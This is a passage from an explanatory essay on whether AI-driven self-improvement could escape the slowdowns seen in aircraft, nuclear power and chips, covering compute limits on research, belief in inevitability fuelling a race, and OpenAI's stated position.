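The best reason to give the older cases less weight is that an AI company can use a new model to help develop its successor within days, without waiting for customers to buy it. Airlines had to buy faster aircraft before manufacturers could afford to design the next ones, and the aircraft couldn't help design them. Aircraft speed and nuclear power stalled largely because customers stopped ordering. A lack of orders can't stop a software loop in the same way if the company already has the computers it needs.

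Chips come closest to a precedent, because engineers designed each generation with software that ran on the previous one. But people still did most of the thinking, and the industry came to need many more of them. None of the other cases shows what happens when the number of researchers can grow as fast as the product improves.

AI research still needs experiments, and experiments need computing power. How far this limits the loop depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a tenfold increase in the productivity of research labour speeds up progress 3.5 times with no extra computing power, a hundredfold increase speeds it up 12.6 times, and the speedup has no upper limit. If instead half of a project's time goes to waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten or skip, making everything else ten times faster speeds up the project only 1.8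 times, and even infinitely fast researchers could only double its pace.

The truth probably lies between the two. A better researcher can often replace five poor experiments with one good one, but can't learn how a large model behaves without training a fairly large one. Large experiments may also become more important as researchers use up the questions that small ones can answer. Companies would then have to wait for chips, power stations and customers, and the older histories would become relevant again.

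### How talk of inevitability affects behaviour

In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that the Singularity was coming, and that it didn't matter that nobody could predict the technical route. Ten years later he added a social reason to expect it, arguing that superhuman machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini warn that if advanced AI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

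Suppose a company expects to gain 10 from a pause if its rivals join and lose 2 if they don't. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that they join is more than one in six. If the company believes the technology is coming whatever anyone does, it will put that chance near zero and keep going. Its rivals can then cite its behaviour as proof that a pause was never possible.

Chipmakers are a partial precedent, since they invested to keep up with Moore's law partly because they expected their competitors to. But Fisher and Severini don't measure how much belief in inevitability has affected AI companies. Profit and national rivalry could drive a race even among people who think AI might easily fail, so correcting the belief might slow the race only a little.

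Belief in a slow, ordinary future can also affect what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor present "normal technology" as a prescription as well as a prediction. If governments follow that prescription and the software loop turns out to be strong, they may have prepared for a change lasting decades when they had only a year or two.

AI companies don't always describe rapid self-improvement as unavoidable. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that rapid self-improvement was not necessarily something to pursue, and that whether to go ahead should depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. In the same post, OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.
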